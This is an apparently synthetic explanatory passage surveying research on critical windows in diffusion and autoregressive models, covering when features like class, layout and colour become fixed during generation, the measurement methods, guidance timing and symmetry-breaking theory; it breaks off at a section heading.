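# When generative models fix the features of their output, and what simple theories predict about sudden shifts

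## What does it mean for a feature to be fixed during generation?

A generative model is a program that has learned from examples to produce new data of the same kind, such as images or text. Most generative models build each output in many small steps. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it. Most chatbots use autoregressive language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Experiments on both types have shown that broad properties of the output, such as the animal in a picture or the answer to a maths problem, often emerge within a small fraction of the steps.

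An image model that draws cats and dogs in equal numbers starts from pure noise, which can become either animal. Late in a run that produces a cat, the image already shows a grainy cat, and the remaining steps only sharpen the fur. Some of the images in between could still become either animal, so if the model finished one of them ten times, it might draw a cat in some pictures and a dog in others. Similarly, a language model writing a story might stop after "Anna drove home from the shelter with her new". If it continues from there several times, some of the stories will be about a cat and others about a dog. If it instead stops one word later, once it has named the animal, the continuations will all be about that animal. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, use similar cat pictures and cat stories to introduce a single account of both kinds of model.

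Here, a *feature* is a property of the finished output that someone can check, such as "shows a cat" or "gives answer B". A feature is fixed once generation has gone far enough that the finished output is almost certain to have it.

### Generation as erasure run backwards

Each main kind of generative model reverses a particular process that destroys information, and the differences between these processes affect everything we can measure.

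Autoregressive models have the simplest erasing process. Take a finished text, delete its last token, then the one before it, and go on until nothing remains. Sampling, which means drawing an output from the model, runs the other way. The network reads the tokens so far and computes a probability for every possible next token; the sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole text of $L$ tokens is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

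$$p(x) = p(x^1)\,p(x^2 \mid x^1)\cdots p(x^L \mid x^1,\dots,x^{L-1}).$$

*Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (Chen and Wang, 2026) treats ordinary language models as the special case of diffusion in which the corruption erases text from right to left.

A Gaussian diffusion model erases by blending. Write a picture as a long list of numbers $x_0$. In a common convention, the noisy version after time $t$ is

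$$x_t = e^{-t}x_0 + \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\;z,$$

where $z$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. At $t=1$ the picture has shrunk to 37% of its original strength, and at $t=5$ to less than 1%. To go back, the sampler must know in which direction to move the canvas, and the *score* supplies this: it is the gradient of the log-density of noisy data, so it points towards canvases that are more probable at that noise level. Knowing the score amounts to knowing the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind the present canvas, because

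$$\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = e^{t}\left(x_t + (1-e^{-2t})\,\nabla\log q_t(x_t)\right),$$

with $q_t$ the density of noisy data at time $t$. For a canvas that could still become either animal, that average is a blur of cats and dogs. Training teaches a network to estimate it. Sampling then starts from pure noise, asks the network for the score, moves the canvas a small step accordingly, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats at the next lower noise level until no noise is left.

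Masked text diffusion erases text by replacing tokens at random positions with a mask symbol. The best-known early example at scale is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model presented in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). At erasure level $t$, each token is masked with probability $t$, independently of the others, so at $t=1$ the whole text is masked. Sampling begins with a fully masked answer of a chosen length. At each step, the network predicts every masked token at once, and the sampler keeps some of these predictions and remasks the rest. A step from level $t$ down to level $s$ remasks a share $s/t$ of the predictions on average, so a step from 0.8 to 0.6 remasks about three quarters of them. If the sampler chooses which predictions to remask at random, the run is a true reversal of the erasing process. In practice, LLaDA can also remask the lowest-confidence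 predictions instead of choosing at random.

Montanari (2023), in *Sampling, Diffusions, and Stochastic Localization*, showed that standard denoising diffusions belong to a wider family that mathematicians had already studied as stochastic localization. Following this work, a *stochastic localization sampler* is any generator that reverses, step by step, a process that erases information from data. Li and colleagues require little more than that each stage of the erasing process depend only on the stage before it. The current canvas or text then contains everything from earlier steps that affects the rest of the run. A real network only approximates the ideal reversal, so Li and colleagues study the distribution that the sampler actually produces, whether or not it matches the training data.

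### Sub-populations, and how to tell them apart

The outputs that share a feature form a *sub-population* of everything the model can produce. We can think of the model as first sampling a label, such as cat or dog, with certain probabilities, and then sampling an image from the sub-population with that label. The network need not contain any such label. The researcher chooses how to divide the outputs, and could instead separate right answers from wrong ones, or safe replies from harmful ones. One sub-population can also contain another, as cats include brown cats.

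How much erasure does it take before nobody could tell erased cats from erased dogs? The usual yardstick is the *total variation distance*, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how well one can tell two distributions apart from a single sample:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

The distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten is $\tfrac12(|0.5-0.9|+|0.5-0.1|) = 0.4$. Suppose someone picks one of these coins at random and tosses it once. The best strategy for guessing which coin it was is to say the biased coin on heads and the fair coin on tails. This succeeds 70% of the time, which is one half plus half the distance. The best possible success rate rises from 50% at distance 0 to 100% at distance 1.

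Erasure never increases the distance between two sub-populations. The distance between clean cat pictures and clean dog pictures is close to 1, and it falls towards 0 under heavy noise. If the two kinds of story about Anna begin alike, the distance between them is 0 as long as the cut falls before the animal is mentioned, and close to 1 as soon as it falls after.

Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, gave the phenomenon its name. A *critical window* is a short stretch of the sampling process in which the model goes from a wider sub-population to a narrower one. The formal definition in *Blink of an eye* marks its two ends by total variation distance, with a small tolerance $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, and with the passage from "any animal" to "cat" as the example, the ends are these:

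- $T_{\text{after}}$ is the largest amount of erasure at which erased cats still lie at a distance of at least 0.99 (that is, $1-\epsilon^2$) from everything else, erased to the same degree.
- $T_{\text{before}}$ is the smallest amount of erasure at which erased cats lie within 0.1 of the erased wider group, here all the animals together.

If the wider group is itself only a part of the model's output, as when brown cats split off from cats, it must also remain at least 0.99 away from everything outside it at $T_{\text{before}}$. The names follow the order of generation, but time is measured by how much has been erased, so a sampler enters the window at $T_{\text{before}}$, when any member of the wider group is still possible, and leaves it at the smaller value $T_{\text{after}}$. In Anna's story the window is one token wide. In an image model it is a range of noise levels, which the formula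 doesn't guarantee to be narrow. Its width depends on the data and on the erasing process. The definition concerns whole groups of outputs, so one particular cat may become certain somewhat earlier or later than the window for cats indicates.

### Two ways of finding the moment

Total variation distances between images or long texts are very hard to compute, so experimenters instead complete unfinished outputs and count how often the feature appears. They do this in two ways.

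In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) ran a diffusion model once and saved the intermediate image at every step. For many of these steps, they resumed generation from the saved image many times, with new randomness each time, and used a classifier to measure the share of finished images with the feature. They plotted this share against the step and attributed the feature to the steps where the curve rose most steeply. For one picture of a horse, most of the rise occurred in a small part of the run.

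The *forward-reverse experiment* starts from a finished output, so it needs no saved states. It partly erases the output, lets the model complete it again, and checks whether the feature has survived. The completion uses the full model, because a model restricted to cats would return cats however much was erased. The feature nearly always survives when very little is erased, but when everything is erased, its survival rate is simply how often it occurs in the model's output generally. For the model of cats and dogs that is half the time, so a survival rate of 50% there means that nothing of the original choice is left. Physicists call this the forward-backward experiment. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) applied it systematically to images, and Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) extended it to text diffusion in *Probing the Latent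 Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*.

For an autoregressive model, the two designs are the same experiment. Cutting a 300-token story back to its first 40 tokens leaves exactly the text the model had written at that point. There is only one way to cut a story to a given length, so the erased output and the saved state are identical, provided the prompt and sampling settings stay the same.

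Diffusion models lack this convenience. There are countless ways to add noise to a finished picture, so the result is almost never a state that the original run passed through. Li and Chen expect the forward-reverse experiment to lose a feature at a lower noise level than resuming does, because the new noise can alter the feature. The gap depends in part on how the sampler uses randomness. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) explains that a sampler with a perfect score can add more or less fresh noise at each step and still produce the same distribution of pictures, but only one noise schedule makes its paths match those of the erasing process run backwards. With that schedule, the two experiments must therefore agree when averaged over many pictures, though they can differ for any single one.

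Deterministic samplers are the opposite extreme, because they inject no noise after the start. Resuming from a saved canvas then reproduces the same picture every time, so the feature appears to have been certain from the first step, and in a sense it was. Beyler and Bach show this with data in two clusters, where the initial noise already determines the cluster under deterministic sampling, but the cluster stays undecided until a definite window under the matched schedule. The forward-reverse experiment is still informative with a deterministic sampler, because the added noise supplies the variation that the sampler lacks. A claim that an image model fixes the class at a certain step therefore means little unless the reader knows the sampler and the experimental design.

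In masked text diffusion, if the sampler fills positions in order of confidence, blanking random positions in a finished output can create patterns of gaps that rarely occur during sampling. Removing text from the right would be no better. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) documents cases in which the final answer, printed at the end, becomes permanent before most of the reasoning printed above it.

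### Predictable, hard to reverse, and caused by what?

"The model has already decided" can mean that an observer could predict the outcome, that the outcome would be hard to change, or that some identifiable part of the network has caused it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A feature can be predictable while an intervention can still change it. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used the internal activations of the image model Stable Diffusion v1.4 to predict surprisingly well where objects would appear in the final picture, before the first denoising step was complete. Yet when they altered those activations early in the run, they could still move an object to another quarter of the picture. By the middle of the run, such interventions no longer changed the layout, though they could still change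 the style. The early predictability is partly explained by the study's use of DDIM, a deterministic sampling method in which the prompt and the initial noise determine the picture unless someone intervenes.

Resistance to interference is also a matter of degree. *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects* (2026) applied pushes of equal path cost in eight successive stretches of the sampling process and measured how far the finished image moved. In one model, the response of the coarsest image component fell from 3.31 in the first stretch to 0.70 in the second and 0.019 in the last. The fall was steep at first and gradual afterwards, with no single point at which change became impossible. The resuming and forward-reverse experiments described earlier do not interfere with the network. They test only whether a feature persists under the model's own randomness, so a feature that persists every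 time may still change under a deliberate push.

In text, the gap between prediction and commitment can run the other way, with a model able to give the right answer at the start but not partway through. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave addition problems to two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3. Asked for the sum immediately, the two versions got 99 and 98 of 100 problems right. When Dalton instead supplied two thirds of a written calculation and then demanded the answer, accuracy fell to between 17% and 22%. It recovered to about 90% or more once the calculation was complete. The partial calculation probably pulls the model towards intermediate results, so the low accuracy need not mean that the network has lost the information. Whether a model can answer now and whether it will keep that answer must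 therefore be measured separately.

Studies of *commitment* address the latter by looking for the point after which the model's preferred outcome no longer changes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupts an agent's reasoning at many points, makes it choose an action at each, and finds the earliest point after which the most probable action stays the same to the end. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes of preference. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) similarly requires the model's own distribution over continuations to stabilise, which is a stronger condition than a researcher being able to predict the answer from the network's internal state. A model can commit to a wrong answer as firmly as to a right one.

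Establishing cause is harder still. Dalton trained probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity off the network's activations, to detect whether a column of the sum receives a carried 1. Just before the model began to write, the probes were right 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. If those activations controlled the calculation, replacing them with activations from a problem with the opposite carry should change the answer to match. In 64 test pairs, a swap at one layer over eight tokens never produced the complete expected answer. The carry may be spread over more tokens or layers than the swap covered, so the result doesn't rule out a causal role for these activations, but the probes' accuracy isn't enough to establish one.

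Dalton's study also distinguishes three senses of "early" that are often confused: early in training, early in the network's layers, and early in the text being generated. Critical windows concern only the position in the text or, in diffusion, the noise level. Layer depth is a separate matter because Olmo-3 sends every token through all 32 of its layers, and Stable Diffusion runs its whole network at each denoising step. An early window therefore occurs in a trained network when it has generated few tokens or the image is still very noisy.

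## When do image models fix the class, layout and details of a picture?

Diffusion models fix the broad features of a picture before the fine ones. Researchers noticed this as soon as these models could generate convincing photographs. They have since measured the noise levels at which a model fixes the class, the layout and the smaller details, and how quickly it fixes each one.

### Large shapes first, details last

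In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) trained models that generate a picture in 1,000 steps. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they displayed the network's estimate of the clean picture at each step and found that large shapes appeared first and details last. They also took noisy images from a model trained on celebrity faces and completed each one several times. The completions of a very noisy image shared only large-scale features, while those of a slightly noisy image differed only in fine details.

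A picture can look finished while more than half of its information is still missing, because much of what the model fixes late in a run is too subtle to see. Ho and colleagues calculated that storing a CIFAR-10 picture exactly with their model took up to 3.75 bits per colour value, of which 1.97 described differences of about one unit on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

A shape visible early can also turn into something else. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) reports that a rough outline appears as early as the first step. In one of its examples, colours and coarse facial features came next, and a blob above the face became a hat. The fine details of the face and clothes appeared last.

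Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, matched noise levels to the stages of this sequence. They added different amounts of noise to pictures, had a trained model restore them, and compared the results with the originals. They measured the noise level by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is $e^{-2t}/(1-e^{-2t})$ in the blending formula given earlier. At ratios below 0.01, the restored picture shared only coarse attributes with the original, such as the overall colour scheme. Between 0.01 and 1 it kept the recognisable content, and above 1 it looked the same as the original. In the formula's time units, the model settles the content between about $t=2.3$ and $t=0.35$.

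These boundaries are round numbers, based on example pictures and on a measure of visual similarity averaged over 200 sets of noisy faces. They still proved useful in training. When Choi and colleagues gave less weight to the low-noise stage, a face model's FID improved from 7.86 to 6.92. FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

### Following a single picture

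Georgiev and colleagues measured when individual features are fixed. Their CIFAR-10 model starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and counts down to step 0. For the horse picture mentioned earlier, the share of completions that showed a horse rose rapidly between about step 650 and step 500, so the class was fixed over roughly 15% of the run.

They also estimated how strongly each training picture pushed a given step towards or away from the final image. Around step 575, as horses became common among the completions, the pictures that pushed hardest towards the final image began to include horses. After step 500, so did the pictures that pushed hardest away from it. By then the model could draw only a horse, so the remaining alternatives were other horses, perhaps of a different colour. The same training picture can help at one step and hinder at another. For a generated red car on a grey background,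 a photograph of a red car on grass was the most helpful picture while the shape was forming and the most harmful one later, possibly because of the grass.

To study a larger model, Georgiev and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2 the prompt "A woman sitting on a unique chair beside a vase". They used 300 denoising steps and drew 60 completions from each point they tested. They then used CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits a picture, to decide which of two descriptions, such as "white blouse" and "dark blouse", better fit each completion. The result settled at different points in the run for different pairs of descriptions, but usually within a short interval for each pair.

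The timing may depend more on the data than on the particular network. When Georgiev and colleagues independently trained many models on CIFAR-10 and ran them with the same sequence of random noise, the models produced nearly indistinguishable pictures.

### Cars, portraits and training data

Li and Chen applied the forward-reverse experiment to Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 250 pictures of a car on an empty street in runs of 500 steps. They added between 350 and 490 steps of noise, and used CLIP to label the background (city, road or field), the size of the car and the intensity of its colour.

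The share of pictures that kept their background dropped by 25% between 480 and 490 steps of noise. The share that kept the size of the car fell by 15% between 470 and 490 steps, and the share that kept the colour fell less sharply, between 450 and 470. More noise corresponds to an earlier point in generation, so the model apparently fixes the background and size first and then the colour, all within about the first tenth of the process.

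The same method can show when a model makes socially sensitive choices. Li and Chen generated 200 portraits of laboratory technicians with the same model and had CLIP label each one as male or female. As the added noise grew from 80 to 84 steps, the share of portraits that kept their label fell from over 80% to roughly 50%. If the model drew men in 80% of such portraits, two unrelated portraits would still agree 68% of the time. The fall to about 50% therefore suggests that the original choice no longer had any effect and that the model drew men and women about equally often. Li and Chen propose that developers who want more varied portraits could limit their intervention to this short window, though they did not test this.

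They did test a use in privacy research, which is to tell whether a particular picture was in a model's training set. A diffusion model should give extra probability to images very close to its training pictures, so training pictures should survive more noise than others. The test adds noise to a candidate picture, has the model complete it ten times, and measures the average distance between the results and the original. A small distance counts as evidence that the picture was in the training set.

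The test performed worse than existing methods on a CIFAR-10 model, with 1,000 training pictures and 1,000 others. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other pictures, it identified 2.3% of the training pictures, while the best existing method identified 24.5%. However, both existing methods missed 11 of the 23 training pictures that the test identified, so it may be worth using alongside them.

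### Using the model as its own classifier

The resuming and forward-reverse experiments need a separate classifier and many completed pictures for every noise level. Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, use the diffusion model itself as the classifier. They measure the *class-conditional entropy*, which is the uncertainty about the class $Z$ that remains once the noisy canvas $X_t$ is known:

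$$H(Z\mid X_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} p(k\mid X_t)\,\log p(k\mid X_t)\Big].$$

Here $p(k\mid X_t)$ is the probability that the canvas belongs to class $k$, and the average is over all canvases at that noise level. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is in bits. For a model that draws equal numbers of cats and dogs, the entropy is 1 bit at pure noise. A canvas that is 90% likely to be a cat contributes 0.47 bits to the average, and one that is 99% likely contributes 0.08. By the end of the run, the entropy is close to 0. The model fixes the class at the noise levels where the entropy changes fastest.

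With natural logarithms, the rate of change has an exact formula:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}H(Z\mid X_t)=\frac{g_t^2}{4}\sum_{j,k}p(j)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[p(k\mid X_t)\,\big\|\nabla\log q_t(X_t\mid j)-\nabla\log q_t(X_t\mid k)\big\|^2\;\Big|\;Z=j\Big].$$

The factor $g_t$ sets how fast the erasing process adds noise, and $\nabla\log q_t(x\mid j)$ is the score for class $j$ alone. Each term multiplies the probability of a rival class $k$ by the squared difference between the scores of the true class and the rival. This product is close to zero at high noise, because the two scores nearly coincide, and also at low noise, because the rival is so improbable that even a wide difference between the scores adds little. The entropy therefore changes mainly in between, where the rival is still plausible and the scores already differ. Handke and colleagues show that for high-dimensional mixtures of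 Gaussian clusters this happens around the *speciation* time, when, according to earlier calculations by physicists, a trajectory commits to one class.

A model with a thousand classes makes many such choices, and the total entropy combines them all. To isolate one choice, Handke and colleagues keep only two groups of classes and measure the uncertainty about which group the canvas belongs to. Comparing cats with dogs then shows when those two separate, regardless of how many other animals the model can draw. Comparing two breeds of cat would isolate a finer choice.

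A trained model doesn't report these probabilities directly, but it can denoise the same canvas under different labels. To compare labels A and B, the estimator begins a run at even odds and lets the sampler take one step under either label. It then calculates how well each label would have predicted the step that actually occurred, and adds the result to the log-odds $\Lambda$ of A against B:

$$\Lambda_{t-1}=\Lambda_t+\log\frac{p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,A)}{p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,B)}.$$

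Each sampler step is a predicted move plus Gaussian noise, so the ratio can be computed by comparing two squared prediction errors. The log-odds give a probability for A at each noise level, which in turn gives an entropy. Averaging the entropy over many runs, half under each label, produces the final curve. The method only works with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, because a deterministic step has no such probability to compare.

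Handke and colleagues made two changes to compare a single class with all the others. They treated the class and the rest as equally likely, since a class that makes up a thousandth of the data would otherwise hardly affect the result. They also used the model without any label as a substitute for the other classes. In tests on artificial mixtures of 200 clusters, assuming equal odds caused most of the error, but this error shrank in higher dimensions and didn't shift the point at which the entropy collapsed.

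With equal odds, the entropy in bits is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Like the total variation distance, this divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The curve therefore tracks the kind of separation that defines a critical window, and researchers can estimate the curve for real pictures.

Handke and colleagues first applied the method to EDM2-XS, a small image model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For most classes, the entropy changed mainly within a single range of intermediate noise levels, which was similar across classes. The model fixed "tiger shark" at higher noise and over a wider range, and "paintbrush" at much lower noise. A picture of a shark usually contains a lot of blue water, which the model can establish early, while a paintbrush may depend on finer structure.

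Handke and colleagues used text prompts to examine smaller differences. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they compared "A wooden chair" with the same prompt plus an extra attribute. The entropy fell early for blue walls and for a picture in black and white, and later for a window or a cat. The order was similar for pictures of a sports car and portraits of an orange cat, where the entropy fell earlier for snow or black and white than for a hat or a cat on top of the car. When they repeated the chair experiment with the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the order was the same and the curves were smoother.

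A feature's timing probably depends more on how much of the picture it covers than on whether it concerns colour or shape. That would explain why this result seems to contradict the car experiment, in which colour settled last. Li and Chen measured the colour of one object, while blue walls and a black-and-white palette affect most of the picture.

### Classifiers, averages and overlapping features

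An unreliable classifier can make any of these measurements misleading about when a feature is fixed. CLIP has to choose one of the descriptions it receives, so it labels a blouse as white or dark even when the picture contains no blouse. In the portrait experiment, nearly a fifth of the labels may already have changed before the sharp drop. Some of those changes may be real changes of gender, and others may be CLIP's mistakes. Georgiev and colleagues checked their CIFAR-10 results with three classifiers, including CLIP, and saw a rapid rise in the same places each time. This agreement is reassuring for ten distinct classes, but less so for a vaguer judgement such as "medium car".

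The entropy method avoids an external classifier but relies on the model's own predictions, whose systematic errors add up from step to step. It also fails when the model doesn't follow the prompt. In one run of the chair experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 left out the cat, so the curve couldn't show when the cat became fixed. Handke and colleagues therefore checked by hand that the model followed the prompts they chose, so their examples favour features it draws reliably.

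Averages can also hide how suddenly individual pictures change. If each of 250 pictures loses its background at a single noise level, but those levels are spread over 20 steps, the average falls gradually across all 20. Similarly, an average entropy of half a bit could mean that half the canvases have an even chance of going either way and the rest are settled, or that every canvas has about an 89% chance of going one way. Georgiev and colleagues avoid this problem by following one picture at a time, but with 60 completions per point, chance typically shifts a share near 50% by six or seven percentage points.

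Features that are fixed at about the same time are hard to separate. A comparison of tiger sharks with all other classes may partly show when open water, rather than the shark, is fixed. Adding blue walls to a prompt can also change the lighting or the furniture. When Georgiev and colleagues traced features back to training pictures, they handled such overlaps by marking the region that contained each feature and analysing only those pixels. This helps isolate a vase on a table, but is less useful for a style that covers the whole image.

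Some features, such as colour, have no natural boundaries. Li and Chen expect that if a picture of an orange car is noised and then denoised, turning the car red or yellow would take less noise than turning it purple. The measured point at which a model fixes the colour therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the colours. Li and Chen's theory of critical windows does not cover this case because it assumes well-separated groups.

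The width of a window also depends on how one measures time. For Gaussian clusters, Handke and colleagues found that in higher dimensions the transition gets narrower relative to the time at which it occurs on one common time scale, but not on another. So one can't directly compare step 490 of 500 in one model with a noise level in another. All of these models are much less advanced than current image generators, whose windows may lie elsewhere.

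### Why guidance helps most at intermediate noise

Large image generators rely heavily on a technique that makes pictures match their prompts more closely, and its effects show what can still change at each noise level. In *classifier-free guidance*, the network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt, usually because its developers hide the prompt in 10–20% of training examples. During sampling, it makes both estimates $D$ of the clean picture, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

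$$D_{\text{guided}} = D(x\mid c) + (w-1)\,\big[D(x\mid c) - D(x)\big],$$

where $c$ is the prompt or class and $w$ the strength of guidance. At $w=1$ the guidance is off. Higher values make pictures crisper and closer to the prompt, but also more alike.

*Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) explains why this should matter only before the class settles. The score without a label is an average of the scores for all classes, weighted by how probable each class is given the current canvas. Once the canvas clearly belongs to class $c$, only the score for $c$ remains in the average, so the two estimates agree and the difference in square brackets vanishes.

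Before that point, guidance moves the canvas towards the class faster. In high dimensions this should do no lasting harm, because the rest of the picture forms later, when guidance no longer has an effect. Pavasovic and colleagues simulated this with two Gaussian clusters. In two dimensions, guidance moved the samples too far from the centre and packed them too closely together, but in 200 dimensions this distortion almost disappeared.

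In experiments on image models, however, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (*Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, 2024) found that guidance is harmful at high noise, useful in the middle and largely unnecessary at low noise. At high noise, it reduces the pictures for a given prompt to a handful of similar templates. In a one-dimensional example of how this can happen, the data for the chosen class had two peaks, and guidance throughout the run pushed almost all samples away from one of them. Switching guidance off at high noise restored both peaks, while switching it off at low noise made little difference.

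They then searched for the best range of noise levels in three ImageNet models. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to the picture. The table gives the results by FID and FD-DINOv2, a similar measure that uses a newer image network to compare the pictures. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Measure | Guidance throughout | Guidance in best range | Best range of $\sigma$ |
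|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | FID | 2.23 | 1.68 | 0.28–2.90 |
| EDM2-S | FD-DINOv2 | 52.32 | 46.25 | 0.60–5.00 |
| EDM2-XXL | FID | 1.81 | 1.40 | 0.19–1.61 |
| EDM2-XXL | FD-DINOv2 | 33.09 | 29.16 | 0.60–5.00 |
| DiT-XL/2 | FID | 3.04 | 2.40 | 0.34–1.02 |
| DiT-XL/2 | FD-DINOv2 | 51.97 | 43.94 | 0.45–1.23 |

EDM2-XXL achieved its best FID with guidance in only 6 of its 32 steps. The EDM2 models' DINOv2 scores improved mainly because their pictures became more varied. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also switched guidance on or off at one step at a time, but this consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that it builds up over several steps.

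Their pictures also provide evidence about layout. When they strengthened guidance only within a limited range of noise levels, below 1.61 in EDM2-XXL and below 5.42 in Stable Diffusion XL, the details became clearer but the colours and overall composition stayed the same. Guidance of this kind apparently could no longer change the layout at those noise levels. This fits the earlier finding by Tinaz and colleagues that interventions in Stable Diffusion could move objects early in the run but not from the middle onwards.

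Handke and colleagues used their entropy curves to study how guidance affects when the class is fixed. In EDM2-XS, the best noise range for guidance by FD-DINOv2 was 0.93–5.28. Guidance in this range made most classes settle at higher noise, and therefore earlier in the run. The effect was strongest for classes such as "tiger shark" that were still settling in that range, and largely absent for classes that settled at low noise. The best range by FID was lower, at 0.27–1.50. Most of the uncertainty about the class was already gone by then, so guidance mainly affected the choice among pictures within the class.

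These results only partly support the theory of Pavasovic and colleagues. As they predict, guidance influences the class mainly before the class has settled. But FID is best when guidance is applied largely after that point, when their theory predicts it should have no effect. With perfect estimates, as in the one-dimensional example of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, guidance can only do harm, so it probably helps real models by compensating for errors in what the network has learned.

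The harm at high noise probably has a different cause. The simulation's clusters have no internal structure, whereas a real class contains many kinds of picture. If the model starts to fix the kind of picture while it is still fixing the class, an early push towards the class will also favour some kinds over others. Pavasovic and colleagues acknowledge that data with subclasses can have several speciation times, but in their account early guidance is harmless only if the model fixes the class before it starts to fix anything within it.

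## Why does gradual denoising produce sudden choices?

A diffusion sampler changes the image only slightly at each step, yet the image's class often settles within a small part of the run. Many physical systems behave this way. When iron cools slowly, its atoms begin to align at a critical temperature, and the iron becomes magnetic in one direction. No law of physics favours that direction, so physicists call the event *spontaneous symmetry breaking*. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, showed that something very similar happens in diffusion models.

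### One resting point becomes two

Their simplest example uses "pictures" that consist of a single number, either −1 or +1 with equal probability. Let $\theta=e^{-t}$ be the strength at which the picture survives in the noisy canvas $x$. It rises from almost 0 at the start of generation to 1 at the end. The average clean picture behind a given canvas is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x]=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\theta x}{1-\theta^2}\right),$$

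where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Early on, the curve is almost flat around the centre. At $\theta=0.2$, a canvas at 0.5 gives an average of only 0.10, while at $\theta=0.8$ the same canvas gives 0.80.

Each sampling step combines a pull towards the centre with a push towards this average. The two balance wherever

$$(1+\theta^2)\,x = 2\theta\tanh\!\left(\frac{\theta x}{1-\theta^2}\right).$$

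At first, the only solution is $x=0$, and it is stable, so if noise pushes the canvas to one side, the canvas drifts back. When $\theta$ reaches $\sqrt{\sqrt2-1}\approx0.64$, at $t\approx0.44$, the centre becomes unstable and two new resting points appear, one on each side. They then move outwards to −1 and +1. The equation closely resembles a standard equation for the strength of a magnet.

The choice is sudden because of feedback. Once the centre is unstable, a canvas slightly to the right of it has an average clean picture further to the right, which pushes the canvas further right. Random noise long before the split has little lasting effect because the canvas returns to the centre, and noise long after the split only shakes the canvas around the resting point it has already reached. Small random differences near the split grow and largely determine the result.

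If the early denoising steps only move the noisy image randomly around a single stable point, a sampler should be able to skip them. Raya and Ambrogioni tested this on models of digits, faces and other photographs by starting from pure noise at progressively later steps of a 1,000-step schedule. Image quality, measured by FID, stayed roughly constant up to a certain starting step and then worsened sharply.

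They also built a faster sampler that starts shortly before the split, from Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real pictures noised to that level. For small celebrity faces generated in five steps, starting at step 400 instead of 800 improved the FID from 48.38 to 31.24. A similar change to another fast sampler made the faces more racially varied. These gains fit the theory but are only indirect evidence for it, because starting late also leaves more of the five steps for the rest of the run.

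Raya and Ambrogioni found more direct evidence by using the trained networks' scores to reconstruct the landscape between pairs of generated pictures. It had one valley at high noise and two later in denoising. These splits came well after the point where starting late began to harm quality, so a real model probably goes through many splits at different times.

### Speciation and collapse

*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) extends this account to data with many dimensions and many training examples. It assumes that the network has learned the exact score of its training set, meaning the score obtained by adding noise to the training pictures themselves. Under this assumption, generation has three regimes. At first, the canvas moves almost like pure noise and could still end in any class. After the *speciation* time $t_S$, its class is fixed, and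 the sampler builds a new member of that class. After the *collapse* time $t_C$, the outcome is fixed to a single training picture, which the sampler reproduces exactly. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same three regimes for discrete data.

Collapse follows from the assumption of an exact score. A perfect reversal of a process that adds noise to 50,000 pictures can only return those 50,000 pictures. At high noise, the noisy versions of different training pictures overlap, so the canvas doesn't yet belong to any one of them. Collapse begins when they stop overlapping. For Gaussian clusters in which each of the $d$ coordinates has variance $\sigma^2$, with $n$ training examples, Biroli and colleagues found

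$$t_C=\frac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{n^{2/d}-1}\right).$$

With $n=50{,}000$, $d=3{,}072$ (the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image) and $\sigma=1$, collapse would begin at $t\approx2.5$, when the image is still mostly noise. Delaying it until $t=0.1$ would require about $10^{1139}$ training examples. Real generators can produce new images because their networks learn a smoother score than the exact one.

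Collapse does happen when a large network has few pictures to learn from. Biroli and colleagues trained models on 200 pictures of scenes from LSUN and, separately, on 2,000 pictures from ImageNet. They resumed each generation run twice from the same partly denoised picture. Past a certain point in the denoising, both completions ended on the same training picture, and the theory predicted that point well.

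Lu and Tang (2026), in *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance*, added a rotating motion to the noising process. In their theory, a suitable rotation changes the speciation time, when the class settles, but not the collapse time. Simulations with Gaussian clusters matched this prediction.

### Two clusters in 3,072 dimensions

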